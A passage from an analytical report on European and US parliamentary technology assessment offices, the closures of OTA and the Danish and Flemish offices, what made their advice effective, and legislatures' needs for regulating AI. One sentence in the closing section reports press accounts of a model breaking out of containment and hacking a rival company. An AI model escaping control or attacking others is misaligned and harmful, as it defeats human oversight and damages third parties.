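The Bundestag, like the Dutch House, could influence the AI Act mainly by pressing its own government, and members who understood language models could do this better. Germany joined France and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models that November, seven months after the Bundestag received a study of the subject. There is no sign that the study influenced the government's position.

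TAB is now studying the potential and risks of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. EPTA lists this study among its members' new projects, along with a German study on using AI to process legal texts in lawmaking. Agents are harder to cover in a quick paper than ChatGPT was in 2023, when anyone could try it in a browser and see roughly what it did. An agent's risks depend on which accounts, files and payment systems its user connects it to.

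Offices have also begun to advise parliaments on their own use of AI. CAPCIT, the Catalan parliament's advisory board, published *AI* (2025), a brief on the opportunities and difficulties AI presents for parliaments and public authorities. TAB has written about AI that interprets speeches in real time. A parliament can act on such advice itself, as the Dutch House did when it reorganised its committees.

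### How quickly the advice on robots aged

The 2017 robotics resolution is a fair test of how long technical advice on AI stays current, because the Parliament returned to the subject in 2020 and again when it negotiated the AI Act. Some of the resolution's technical assumptions were out of date within four years.

The first concerned what the law should cover. Members wanted the EU to define a smart robot as something with "at least a minor physical support". STOA's study, whose scenarios were meant to reach to 2050, had the same focus, since all seven of its fields involved machines acting in the physical world. A year later this still seemed sensible, and people who worried about liability were mostly thinking of self-driving cars. By October 2020 the Parliament was writing about "AI-systems" whose activities could be physical or virtual. ChatGPT, which led members to rewrite the AI Act,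 has no physical support, so it would have fallen outside the 2017 definition.

In 2017 members declared that "it must always be possible" to put an AI system's computations into a form that humans can comprehend. This was partly a demand, but it also assumed that engineers could do it. In 2020 they acknowledged that some systems were so opaque that finding out which code, input or data had caused harm could be extremely expensive or even impossible. The large neural networks behind chatbots have since made the problem worse.

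Nevejans warned in 2016 that any text on AI would soon become obsolete and that a new discovery could open up entirely unforeseen prospects. Her example was a tiny, long-lasting energy source that would let microscopic robots power themselves, but the surprise came from software.

The legal reasoning stayed relevant much longer than the descriptions of the technology. A chatbot in 2023 raised the same questions as a care robot in 2016: who should pay when a machine causes harm, whether the victim must prove fault, and whether owners should have to insure themselves. In 2020 the Parliament asked for digital products to be brought clearly under the law on defective products, and in 2024 the EU revised that law to cover software, including AI. The Commission decided in 2025 to withdraw a separate proposal on liability for AI.

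## Offices that lost their funding: the United States, Denmark and Flanders

When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the Danish and Flemish parliaments had been without a publicly funded assessment office for about ten years. The US Congress had closed OTA, the model for the European offices, in 1995.

### The United States: a vote to cut Congress's own budget

In its last year OTA had a budget of $21.9 million and a legal limit of 143 full-time staff. It also hired people for particular projects, which is probably why some counts of its staff are higher. To keep either party from controlling it, Congress gave it a board of six senators and six representatives, half Democrats and half Republicans, whichever party had the majority. OTA produced about 750 studies in all, on subjects including acid rain, health care and lie detectors.

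Complaints about the office began long before 1995. In *Fat City*, a 1980 book on government waste, the Washington Times journalist Donald Lambro called OTA an "unnecessary agency" that repeated work done elsewhere in government. The Reagan administration thought well of the book. OTA then annoyed the president's supporters by doubting that his planned defence against nuclear missiles would work, and some Republicans came to see the office as biased against them. Other members of Congress thought it was too slow. A report took about two years, as long as a term in the House of Representatives, so members who asked for a study might have voted on the subject, or lost their seats, before it arrived.

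In November 1994 the Republicans won both houses of Congress. They had promised smaller government and wanted to start with Congress itself. OTA accounted for only about 1 per cent of the legislative branch's budget, but closing it would let the new majority say it had abolished a whole agency. Some of OTA's staff wore T-shirts protesting that Congress also meant to raise the Library of Congress's budget by nearly twice what OTA cost.

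OTA had defenders in both parties. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, said Congress was cutting off "one of the most important arms of Congress" and proposed keeping the office on a smaller budget. The House agreed in June 1995 by 228 to 201. In July the Senate set aside a similar proposal by 54 to 45, and the final spending bill left OTA out. Five senators could have reversed the Senate's vote by changing sides, so the closure was not inevitable.

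In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber concluded that OTA's neutrality was a strategy for survival. A president's adviser gains by being loyal to the president, but OTA worked for many committees whose members disagreed with each other, so it would have lost clients by taking sides. On Bimber's account, the strategy largely worked, and bias was not the main reason for the closure. But an office that takes care not to offend anyone may give nobody a strong reason to fight for it. The votes of 1995 are consistent with this. Most of the House was willing to keep OTA, but too few people in Congress made it a priority when the two houses settled the final bill.

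### Denmark: a small item in a large agreement

The Danish Board of Technology, known abroad for its citizen panels, nearly closed in 2001. A new government led by the Liberal Party put it on a list of councils and committees to abolish, known as the "death list". Parliament quickly rescued the Board, but it lost a substantial part of its budget, according to Ganzevles and van Est.

Over the next ten years Danish politics divided more firmly into a left and a right bloc. The parties talked to each other less and had less use for assessments meant to help them find common ground. In about the last five years before the Board's closure, requests for parliamentary hearings fell sharply. Hearings were the Board's most direct way to influence a law. For each one, it brought a panel of politicians and a panel of experts together for a day, often between two readings of a bill.

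The Board lost its grant in a research funding agreement that a new centre-left government and the opposition parties made on 15 November 2011. The agreement raised the national research reserve for 2012 by 300 million kroner, to 986 million. The research ministry's draft of the closure law, *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2011), listed the Board's grant as one source of the money. The grant was 10.5 million kroner, or 3.5 per cent of the increase. Universities received 229 million kroner for basic research under the agreement, according to the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Comprehensive agreement on research funding*.

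Some of the negotiators may not have realised that they were closing the Board. A letter sent the next day, *Nedlæggelse af Teknologirådet* (Klüver, 2011), reported rumours that they had been assured it would survive. According to the rumours, they were removing only the basic grant, and Parliament was supposed to set money aside to buy the Board's services instead. Klüver and the two board members who signed the letter with him said the story was uncertain. The ministry had just told them to expect a closure bill the following Monday.

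EPTA (2011) quickly protested in an open letter to all members of the Danish parliament on 18 November. In the consultation on the draft law, the Board received much more support, from Denmark and abroad, than the politicians had expected.

A misunderstanding could explain the agreement, but not why members didn't reverse it in the months that followed. The research minister, Morten Østergaard, introduced the closure bill in February. In his *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (2012), he told Parliament that the bill was meant to carry out the agreement, but he also mentioned a wish to open up the field that the Board had covered. That wish is slightly at odds with his written answer in March, the ministry's *Svar på L 79* (2012), in which he said that the closure was no criticism of the Board's work, only a necessary change of priorities. In April the parliament's research committee praised the Board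 for its independence, impartiality and new thinking, and in the same report recommended passing the bill unchanged (Folketinget, *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet*, 2012).

The Board had suggested in January that it could continue as a private foundation, and the foundation took over its work on 20 June 2012. The state contributed about €1 million towards the cost of the change and the deficit expected in the first two years, but gave no permanent grant. Østergaard (2012), in *Svar på L 79*, had argued that a fixed grant would defeat the purpose of the closure, and that Parliament could pay for particular services if it wanted them.

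Folketinget's *Beretning om en midlertidig ramme for et samarbejde med Fonden Teknologirådet* (2012) proposed a temporary arrangement with the foundation for 2012 and 2013. Two members of parliament would sit on the foundation's board of representatives, mainly because the foundation needed some tie to Parliament to remain in EPTA. A committee that wanted the foundation's help would have to apply to Parliament for money for each project. The foundation told EPTA that it needed closer relations with individual committees in 2013 and 2014 to keep its parliamentary role.

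The foundation does not seem to have obtained them. Since 2017 it has been only an associate member of EPTA, which suggests that its formal tie to Parliament had lapsed or become very weak. It changed its name to Democracy X in 2024. According to EPTA's *Denmark*, its projects often involve Danish members of parliament. It is now one of many outside organisations that Parliament can hire. It did become more independent in one respect, because politicians cannot abolish a private foundation.

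### Flanders: a year of review

On 24 October 2011, three weeks before the Danish agreement, the Flemish Parliament decided to close its Institute Society and Technology. The decision was deliberate, since a working group of members had been discussing the institute's future for almost a year.

The institute had eight staff, offices in the parliament building and about €1.3 million a year from Parliament, down from €1.5 million. Eight politicians and eight outside experts sat on its board. Parliament had created it unanimously in 2000, but its main advocates had been Social Democrats and Greens, and some politicians still associated it with those parties. After the 2009 election moved Flanders to the right, the parties began to look for savings. The working group, set up in November 2010, examined the institute and two other bodies attached to Parliament, one for peace research and one for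 children's rights. The Green representative left in May 2011, complaining that the others had concluded too hastily that the bodies should close.

All the other parties approved the decision. They argued on principle that a parliament should not finance research that other organisations can do better. They separated the institute's research from its advice to members. A committee of members and scientists, modelled on the one in Catalonia, was to take over the advice, but Parliament soon dropped this plan. In July 2012 the Flemish government moved the research and much of the budget to VITO, a technological research institute that works for government and industry. The institute's staff could apply their experience there. The institute ceased to exist on 1 January 2013.

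There is good evidence that members of parliament had lost interest by then. In November 2010, the month the working group was set up, the institute held a three-day festival on digital technology in the parliament building, and fewer than five members were in the audience over the second and third days. Few politicians wanted to take part in a session called "Meet the politician 2.0", though the institute had expected them to welcome it. When the institute presented its study of people left behind by digital technology to two committees in February 2011, ten to fifteen members came, and no resolution followed. This account is especially credible because one of its authors was a senior project manager at the institute. He conceded that readers might wonder whether the festival had contributed to the closure.

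### Weighing the causes

| Possible cause | OTA | Danish Board of Technology | Flemish institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | More important as a symbol than as a sum | The official reason | Pressure to save after the 2009 election |
| Partisanship | Strong among some Republicans | Clear in 2001 but not in 2011 | Some members linked it to the left |
| Weak demand | Complaints that reports came too late | Far fewer requests for hearings | Few members at events |
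| Accident | No sign of one | Possible in the first agreement | No sign of one |

The savings alone were too small to explain the closures. In Denmark the state contributed about 7.5 million kroner to the new foundation, or most of a year's grant. The Board had also started EU contracts worth more than 13 million kroner in 2011, so it was bringing in more than it cost the state. In Flanders much of the money moved from Parliament's budget to the government's. Cost probably still mattered, because politicians who need savings look for items that few people will defend, and most voters had never heard of these offices.

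Party hostility explains the American closure and the Danish "death list" better than it explains the 2011 decisions to close the Danish and Flemish offices. By then, the two offices' longtime supporters had stopped defending them. A centre-left government abolished the Danish Board with the support of every party in the agreement, and the Flemish Social Democrats voted to close an institute they had helped to found.

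Weak demand probably contributed to both European closures, and it made the offices more vulnerable to the other causes. A parliament that regularly needed its office's hearings would have noticed at once if a budget deal had removed them by mistake. The evidence is more mixed for OTA, because committees were still requesting its studies and a majority of the House voted to save it.

OTA and the Flemish institute lost their funding even though OTA had twelve members of Congress on its board and the Flemish institute had eight members of parliament. Danish law, by contrast, barred members of parliament from the Board's governing body, so hardly any of them had a personal stake in the Board when the parties divided up the research money.

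### Did good work help?

All three offices had produced work that legislators used or outsiders praised. The Danish Board's energy project, which ran from 2004 to 2007, involved Parliament more closely than most assessments do. A panel of members from every party held four public hearings and asked for a scenario in which, by 2025, Denmark would halve its oil use from the 2003 level and its carbon dioxide emissions from the 1990 level. Four institutions built a computer model to work out how. According to Ganzevles and van Est's Danish chapter, all the parties supported the scenarios, which contributed to the 2007 negotiations on a national energy strategy. The parties ended the Board's grant in 2011.

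The Flemish institute also had a respectable record. Three independent academics gave it a favourable evaluation after its first five years. By the institute's own count, Parliament based six resolutions on recommendations from its 62 projects, although the institute's list names only five. The resolutions were not binding, but STOA and TAB would have welcomed such explicit references to their own work.

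Good work may have helped the offices' staff and methods survive. After the consultation showed how many organisations valued the Board's work, the Danish ministry looked for a way to continue it, and the Flemish government found the institute's researchers a new home. But good work did not save the public grant in Denmark or the Flemish institute's place in Parliament. Members could admire an office's reports and still prefer to spend the money on something else.

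Caution did not protect the Flemish institute either. It avoided opinion articles and television interviews, partly because it feared budget cuts or even "sudden death". This may have helped it avoid making some enemies, but it also left the public with little reason to object when Parliament closed it. Bimber's account of OTA suggests a similar problem.

### What the legislatures lost

The losses are hard to measure. No known study compares the laws these legislatures passed before and after the closures, and many other things changed in the same years. Klüver and his colleagues predicted that Denmark would save 10 million kroner and lose knowledge worth more than twice as much, but they were defending their own institution and gave no calculation that anyone could check.

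The Danish and Flemish parliaments lost some services when their offices lost funding. The Danish Board could choose its own subjects, pay for the work from its grant and take the results straight to members, whereas the foundation first has to find a client. In Flanders, the institute could ask a committee's chair for a chance to present a study, and it had a near monopoly on involving ordinary citizens in such work. Flemish members had wanted an office of this kind partly because they felt they could not find an independent expert for their hearings on the dioxin food scandal of the late 1990s. The work moved to VITO, which has the researchers but answers to the government and its customers, so the move did not give Parliament the independent expertise it had wanted.

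Supporters of the closures could reply that legislators have plenty of other sources. Østergaard told the Danish committee that many organisations contribute knowledge to political decisions and that the foundation would find its natural place among them. The American version is stronger, because Congress now has a substantial replacement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, began a small technology assessment pilot in 2002. In January 2019 it created a separate science and technology team with the equivalent of 49 full-time staff, and the team has since grown to more than 100. Its recent entries in EPTA's list of projects include an assessment of AI in cybersecurity.

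A majority looking for a quick saving would find the GAO's team harder to abolish than OTA, because the team belongs to a much larger agency that Congress needs for other reasons. An outside review that Congress had requested, published in October 2019, recommended investing more in the GAO and the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions.

But Congress received no technology assessments from the GAO for about seven years after OTA closed, and it waited 24 years for a full team, while search engines, smartphones and social media spread. Unlike OTA, the GAO's team has no board of members from both parties to choose its subjects, and its 100 or so staff also do work other than technology assessment. Ganzevles and van Est classed OTA among the offices shaped mainly by parliament and science, but thought that government and society also did much to shape the GAO's work.

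Some members of Congress evidently think the gap remains. House Democrats tried to revive OTA in 2019, the year the GAO set up its team, and a bill introduced in 2026 would create a new congressional office. These efforts show that OTA still has supporters, though having supporters did not prevent it from losing its funding in 1995.

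## What separated advice that was used from advice that was ignored

The Danish and Flemish offices lost their funding even though their work had a good reputation. Quality did not determine whether legislators used a particular report either. STOA hired outside experts to study both breast implants and nanotechnology. A directive followed the breast implant study, but the nanotechnology study had no known effect. The table compares fourteen projects from six offices, including these two.

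| Technology | Office | Who asked | Timing | Form | Cross-party backing | Strongest demonstrable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene technology, 1987 | Danish Board of Technology | No known request | After the 1986 law, around the time of the research programme | Citizens' statement | Not known | Possibly the exclusion of animals from the programme |
| Sänger spaceplane, 1993 | TAB | Bundestag committee | Before a decision on the programme | Report with three options | Unanimous committee | Bundestag chose an option and the government cut the work |
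| Infertility, 1993 | Danish Board of Technology | No known request | Over two years before the first bill | Citizens' statement | Parties deeply divided | None on the law |
| Modified crops, 1998 | OPECST | Government, for the conference | No bill; ministers had set their policy | Citizens' statement and a member's report | Unanimous within OPECST | Support for the existing policy |
| Echelon, 1998–99 | STOA | One member, then a committee | No bill possible | Expert studies | Groups disagreed on how to investigate | Year-long inquiry and a non-binding resolution |
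| Bioethics, 1999 | OPECST | Parliament, by law | Five years before the revised law | Report by two members | All parties sit in OPECST | Contribution to a new agency |
| Breast implants, 2000 | STOA | Petitions Committee | A year before a resolution | Report with a preferred option | Not known | Similar resolution, then a directive |
| Nanotechnology, 2003 | TAB | All party groups | No bill; before the parties' motions | Report with recommendations | Consensus | Motion that led to a legal review |
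| Energy, 2004–07 | Danish Board of Technology | Not known | Before talks on a national strategy | Hearings and scenarios | Panel from every party | Contribution to the talks |
| Nanotechnology, 2007 | STOA | One member | No related bill | Expert study | None known | None |
| Mitochondrial donation, 2013–14 | POST | No known request | Nearly two years before the vote | Briefing without recommendations | Written for all sides | None on the vote |
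| Robots, 2016 | STOA | Legal affairs committee | While members drafted a resolution | Foresight study and help with drafting | Large majority for the resolution | Voluntary charter in the annex |
| Parliament's digital committee, 2020 | Rathenau Institute | Temporary committee | Before the House chose a design | Comparison of parliaments | Seven members from seven parties | Design that avoided a German weakness |
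| ChatGPT, 2023 | TAB | Bundestag committee | Eight months before agreement on the AI Act | Quick background paper | TAB's consensus rule | Public committee session |

### Requests and timing

Committees asked for several of the studies they later used. The Bundestag committee that requested TAB's Sänger study adopted one of its options. But a committee also requested TAB's study of ChatGPT, which is not known to have changed Germany's position on the AI Act. The Bundestag could vote on Sänger, whereas the government negotiated the AI Act. A request is therefore most useful when the committee making it also has a decision to make. According to EPTA, the European Parliament's governing bureau made STOA permanent in 1988 on condition that it offer its services to all standing committees. Almost twenty years later, STOA's nanotechnology study still came from one member's idea.

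Advice that arrives early helps if members can still change their minds. TAB finished its first nanotechnology report before the German parties had taken sides, and the governing parties drew on it heavily in their motion. The Danish infertility conference was also held early, but the parties were already divided over values.

### Procedure, parties and members

When a report has a formal place in parliamentary procedure, somebody has to deal with it. OPECST's bioethics reviews had such a place, and the 1999 review helped lead to the creation of the Agence de la biomédecine. The 2018 review had the same status, but the French Parliament decided against its position on unexpected genetic findings. STOA's first Echelon study had no guaranteed audience and still led to an inquiry.

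A report is harder to dismiss as the work of an opponent when all the parties control the office that wrote it. Shared control probably helped TAB on nanotechnology, where members of three parties publicly credited its advice. It made little difference to policy on genetically modified crops in France, where ministers mostly kept to their existing position despite OPECST's unanimous vote.

The Danish energy project is a good argument for involving members directly, since all the parties supported the scenarios their members had requested. A member who has worked on a report can keep arguing for it after the experts have finished. But a binding directive also followed STOA's report on breast implants, which four hired experts wrote. In that case, the women who had petitioned for a ban may have done the arguing instead.

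### Publicity and recommendations

Press attention helped bring about the Echelon inquiry, but no law followed. The Sänger study had a more definite result without any known press campaign.

Explicit recommendations have a mixed record. The experts on breast implants told Parliament which option they preferred, and Parliament asked for much the same thing. The Danish genome panel asked just as clearly for limits on fetal screening and did not get them. Advice can also be useful without a recommendation. The Dutch MPs who designed the digital affairs committee made most use of the finding that the equivalent German committee had little power.

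None of the seven explanations is enough on its own, but most of the successful projects had three things in common. Members had a decision coming up, their parliament had the power to make it, and enough of them were undecided that the outcome was still open. This was true of Sänger, breast implants, the French agency, Danish energy policy, the robot charter and the Dutch committee. TAB's nanotechnology report also fits the pattern, because it affected research funding more than chemicals law, which was mostly made at European level.

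The weaker cases each lacked at least one of these conditions. STOA's nanotechnology study was not connected to any decision. On Echelon, French crops and the AI Act, someone else made the main decisions. Members disagreed over values on infertility and mitochondrial donation, and they also could not amend the text on mitochondrial donation. The Danish gene technology panel of 1987 cannot be classified without its exact date.

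### Close to parliament or apart from it

Scholars have paid more attention to the offices themselves, especially how close they should be to parliament. In a note for STOA, Delvenne summarised Petermann's 2000 distinction between "instrumental" and "discursive" offices. An instrumental office supplies expert analysis and options to parliament and its committees, and is usually part of parliament. A discursive office tries to encourage informed public debate.

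Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez (2003), in *Shaping the impact*, used this distinction to explain how much influence offices have. They classed TAB, POST, STOA, OPECST and the Flemish institute as instrumental, and the Danish, Dutch and Swiss offices as discursive. In their view, an office needs access to decision-makers and allies who will support its conclusions, but it is hard to have both. Members trust an instrumental office because they regard its work as their own. The office has to be loyal to keep that trust, so it can't easily build alliances with industry, scientists or campaigners. A discursive office is freer to find allies, but members feel less attached to its reports.

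The value of access to committees depends on the political system. Committees of the US Congress had considerable power over legislation, so an office that advised them could reach the people making a decision. In most European parliaments, the government writes the bills and a disciplined majority passes them, so a committee may be unable to do much with even an excellent report. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez therefore expected European offices to do best when they also had supporters outside parliament.

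Researchers compared the offices using questionnaires and interviews with the offices' leaders. The offices had the most effect on knowledge and the least on action, and close ties to parliament did not seem to guarantee more influence on legislation. The few examples of strong influence were mostly Danish. One was a report on food and genes, which started a debate that led to a law on genetically modified food, but the Danish interviewees said it was very difficult to separate the report's effect from other causes. Because the findings rely on the offices' own leaders, they are better evidence of what those leaders believed about their offices' influence than of the influence itself.

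In a study for STOA (European Parliament, 2012), Enzing and colleagues found support for both independence from parliament and closeness to its members. They thought independent offices such as Switzerland's TA-SWISS had the most visible effects on knowledge and opinions, and that offices active in the media were particularly good at getting legislators interested. But they also thought it important to involve members in the work. POST's move into the UK Parliament convinced its first director, Michael Norton, that the office should be near the members it served.

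Part of the disagreement arises because the offices have different aims. OPECST and POST write mainly for decision-makers. TA-SWISS pays outside researchers to write long reports, likely to be read mainly by students and specialists, then produces short versions for legislators and the public. In the impact statements EPTA published in 2012, some offices pointed to use by members of parliament and others to visibility in the media. The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future told EPTA that its most important impact was "having and using visionary power", which would be hard to measure. An office that mainly wants to inform the public will look weak if it is judged by how many amendments it inspired.

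The Swiss office has also moved in the opposite direction from POST, away from Parliament. Members of parliament could once sit on its steering committee, but by 2012 they no longer did. Its director admitted that he was still asked, "What's TA-SWISS?", and people inside and outside the office told Ganzevles and van Est's researchers that it needed closer relations with Parliament.

Whether an office is inside or outside parliament matters less than this dispute suggests, because an independent office can work closely with members on a particular project and an office inside parliament can fail to. The Rathenau Institute is outside the Dutch parliament, but it had its clearest effect when a parliamentary committee commissioned the comparison published as Rathenau Instituut's *More grip on digitisation* (2020). Danish law kept members of parliament off the Board of Technology's governing body,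 yet members from every party held its energy hearings. STOA belongs to the European Parliament and has a panel of members, but only one of them came to its nanotechnology workshop.

Closeness to parliament did not guarantee survival either. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez warned that governments might stop funding discursive offices if private organisations took up similar work, and the Danish minister who closed the Board made a similar argument. But the Flemish institute, which Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez had classed as instrumental, closed at almost the same time.

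### Whether decisions are the right test

In 2000 Hennen, of the institute that runs TAB, argued against judging such offices by their effect on political decisions. In Hennen's view, their task was to prepare knowledge relevant to decisions and to include social groups that normally had no part in technology policy, so that politicians would consider more points of view. By this standard, the advice may still have been good if a parliament heard all the important arguments and then rejected the option the experts preferred.

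Hennen was right that an office should not expect parliament always to follow its advice. Voters elect members of parliament to make these choices, and an office whose proposals always became law would have power that nobody voted to give it. But almost any competent report adds some relevant knowledge, so it is hard to see how an office could fail his test. A parliament could spend the same money on more librarians or legal advisers, and it needs some way to compare these options.

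Hennen and Nierling wrote in *TA as an Institutionalized Practice* (2015) that supporters and staff had to keep proving an office's usefulness, even after years of successful work, because politicians and their priorities changed so quickly. The Swiss Parliament, for example, sets TA-SWISS's budget every four years.

Switzerland has tried to evaluate its office, TA-SWISS, without counting laws. Three experts from the Dutch office, the Austrian office and OTA conducted the first evaluation in 1996. TA-SWISS hired a consulting firm, Evaluanda, for the second in 2002, because experts from other offices often worked with TA-SWISS and might have a conflict of interest. The firm surveyed about 200 people who took part in the office's work or followed it closely, and did three case studies. It found that Parliament and the federal administration valued the work more than before, but that the audience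 was still fairly small and reserved.

A funder could also ask how many reports reach key members. Alf Holmelid, a Norwegian member of parliament, guessed that key people there were highly aware of perhaps 30 per cent of the Norwegian office's topics. A parliament could check such a guess by asking committee members, a few months after each report, what they remembered and whether it had changed any question they asked or amendment they wrote. The answers would measure the office's influence on knowledge and opinion, which Hennen considered the proper aim, and could show that it had little.

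### Online gambling in Norway

The Norwegian Board of Technology's study of online gambling is a useful test of the three conditions because they were not based on it. The government had decided to remove slot machines from shops and cafés to reduce addiction, and many players were likely to go online instead. The government was already considering how to regulate online gambling, so a decision was coming up, and Parliament had the power to make it, at least for companies in Norway. The Board's own staff came up with the idea for the study, and nobody in Parliament had asked for it.

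The Board began with a conference at which officials, the gambling industry, addiction experts and a former gambling addict debated whether new rules were needed. It then set up a small expert group that included a lawyer, an addiction researcher, a police investigator, someone from a bank and a representative of the Norwegian Poker Association. The group described the advantages and drawbacks of three approaches to regulation and concluded that none would solve the whole problem. The Board sent the group's work to Parliament as a newsletter and presented it to the culture committee and the culture ministry.

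As the conditions suggest, politicians paid attention to the newsletter. The government referred to it in its 2007–08 bill, and it came up in parliament's debate on the bill and in later debates on gambling. But the government chose to ban Norwegian financial institutions from transferring money between players and gambling companies. The expert group had not recommended this, because players could easily get around it with payment services such as PayPal.

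So Norwegian politicians used the advice in their debate without following it. One explanation is that the government could give orders to Norwegian banks but not to foreign gambling sites, and thought an imperfect ban better than none. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez suggest another explanation, which is that organisations often collect more information than they need to make a decision because having it makes the decision look more legitimate. A government can get this legitimacy by citing a report, whether or not it follows the report's advice. The three conditions may therefore help predict whether advice enters a debate, but they are a poor guide to whether anyone will act on it.

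### Anti-ageing medicine in Switzerland

TA-SWISS's study of anti-ageing medicine was much less likely to be used. The staff proposed the subject because people were living longer and companies were selling treatments they said would make old age healthier. No bill on the subject was before Parliament, and politicians had shown little interest.

Astrid Stuckelberger and Philippe Wanner of the University of Geneva led the study. They and their co-authors consulted more than 40 experts in Switzerland and others abroad. They found that many treatments lacked good clinical trials and that nobody controlled the growing market. They wanted better trials, safety checks on new procedures and compulsory labelling. TA-SWISS also held discussions with ten elderly people and seven carers, who approved of treatments that would help old people stay independent but disliked cosmetic ones.

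One of the twelve people who supervised the study was a member of parliament. In March 2008 she submitted a postulate, a formal request for the government to examine a question, and 19 colleagues signed it. She asked for a national research programme on whether anti-ageing products were safe and effective, among other things. TA-SWISS published its short summary in April and the full 304-page book in August, so she evidently did not need either publication to act.

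The government rejected the request in May. It said that researchers should propose such programmes themselves, and that existing authorities already dealt with most of the questions. But it recommended that those authorities consider anti-ageing medicine in their work. The National Council, the lower house, took no action for two years, and the postulate expired.

This outcome roughly fits the three conditions, since Parliament had no decision to make, but the postulate does not fit them. Involving one member early put the subject on Parliament's agenda and made the government reply, but did not persuade the government or make the other members care.

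### How far the evidence goes

The two extra projects are not a fully independent test. The Norwegian office's staff chose the gambling project for Ganzevles and van Est's study partly because they thought the expert group had worked so well. Jon Fixdal, who managed the gambling project and called it "the best project I have ever run", helped to write the Norwegian chapter, and TA-SWISS staff helped to write the Swiss chapter. Both chapters still report disappointing results, which makes them more credible on those points.

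Fourteen cases are also too few to separate seven explanations. Even if each factor were simply present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations, and several factors tend to occur together. For example, a committee that asks for a study is more likely to have a decision coming up and to discuss the results. Anyone who knows that members listened to a report can also easily decide that it came "before positions hardened".

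The available cases also overrepresent advice that was used. Offices prefer to write about their successes, and outside researchers need documents, which unread reports usually leave few of. STOA's nanotechnology study is an exception only because its contractors were unusually frank. If many ignored reports were also requested by a committee and well timed, these advantages would matter less than they seem to.

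Nearly all the evidence also comes from countries that already had an office. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez pointed out this bias in 2003, and it persists. *TA Practices in Europe* came from PACITA, an EU-funded project that tried to spread technology assessment to more countries between 2011 and 2015. *Cosmopolitan technology assessment?* (2021), written by two researchers who took part in PACITA, argues that established offices dominated the project and that newcomers came to rely on those offices' methods and knowledge. It draws partly on 39 interviews in Portugal and the Czech Republic, neither of which had an office. Ideas about what makes advice effective may therefore reflect what a few northern and western European offices believe about themselves.

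The negative findings are the most secure, because a single exception can show that a committee's request or a unanimous vote does not guarantee influence. The three conditions need a harder test. A researcher could draw reports at random from the offices' lists, record which ones met the conditions, and only then look up what parliament did with them.

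## What a legislature needs in order to regulate AI

Members of parliament used technical advice most when they faced a decision, had the power to make it and had not yet made up their minds. On AI, they may meet all three conditions and still have no independent expert who can answer their questions in time. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, admitted that his colleagues had to "dramatically increase the base knowledge of Congress" to legislate meaningfully, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026). The Federation, a research and advocacy group, wants Congress to rebuild the technology assessment office it stopped funding in 1995.

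### What is new about AI

AI systems gain new abilities within months. In early 2023, members of the European Parliament were rewriting a two-year-old bill because of ChatGPT, which mostly answered questions. By 2026, legislators also had to consider agents that act by themselves. The Federation pointed to press reports from September 2026 that a model had broken out of containment and hacked a rival company.

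Legislators had more time to regulate biotechnology and nanotechnology than they have with AI. France has revised its bioethics law every seven to ten years, and the 1999 review was still useful when the law changed in 2004. Members of the Bundestag praised TAB's 2003 report on nanotechnology four years after it appeared. Information technology is more like AI. In 2019, just after Facebook had announced plans for its own financial system, LegBranch's *Bring back the OTA?* argued that reports that took years to write no longer suited the pace of change.

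A few companies hold many of the important facts about AI. The developer of an advanced model knows what data went into it, how it performed in safety tests and what its unreleased successor can do, while outsiders know mainly what the developer publishes. Biotechnology companies also knew more than legislators, but Ciba-Geigy had to apply for permission before it could sell its maize in the EU. Nanotechnology manufacturers themselves did not know what their particles did in the lungs. AI presents both problems, because developers withhold some facts and cannot fully explain why their own models behave as they do. The European Parliament knew even less about the Echelon surveillance network and had to infer that it existed.

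The companies that have the facts are also eager to help write the law. The Federation reported that lobbyists for AI companies have been circulating draft bills in Congress. One would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A member without technical help may not see how hard it would be to prove "imminent" harm from a model that nobody has used yet. Moran wrote in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) that six of the largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. That is about 350 lobbyists, while about a hundred people at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) cover all of science and technology for Congress. Moran was arguing for more staff, and many of these lobbyists work on subjects other than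 AI, but so do many of the GAO's analysts.

AI also affects the work of almost every committee. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, has found parliamentary activity on AI in 67 countries (*Parliamentary actions on AI policy*, 2025, updated monthly). In Austria, the committee on equal treatment discussed deepfakes in March 2026, and the education committee was due to review a report that covered AI in schools. This is the least new of the difficulties AI poses. Nanotechnology had uses ranging from car tyres to sunscreen, and the Dutch House set up its digital affairs committee because digital technology had already spread across the work of its other committees. But a committee that deals with AI once or twice a year will struggle to follow a technology that changes between its meetings, particularly if it can't get the facts from the developers.

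### The bill for a Congressional Office of Technology

Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the 1972 law that created it. On 29 October 2026 five members of the House, led by the California Democrat Mark Takano, introduced a bill to revive it as the Congressional Office of Technology. The other sponsors are the Democrats Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster, and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. Takano said in the sponsors' press release, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), from Rep. Don Beyer's office, that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future".

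The office would have to answer questions within two weeks, Will (2026) reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*. It would also report on scientific and technical trends of national importance. Scientists and engineers could join it for up to a year while on leave from universities, companies or research groups. Both parties would help govern it, and it would write longer assessments as well as quick answers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*.

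An earlier version of the bill, the *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), is more detailed, though the 2026 text may differ. Any member could request an assessment. The office would publish its completed findings, share preliminary ones with Congress and help members with the technical side of their bills. A board of members would still supervise it, but the leaders of both parties in each house would choose the board jointly. Under the 1972 law, the Speaker appoints the House members and the president pro tempore appoints the senators.

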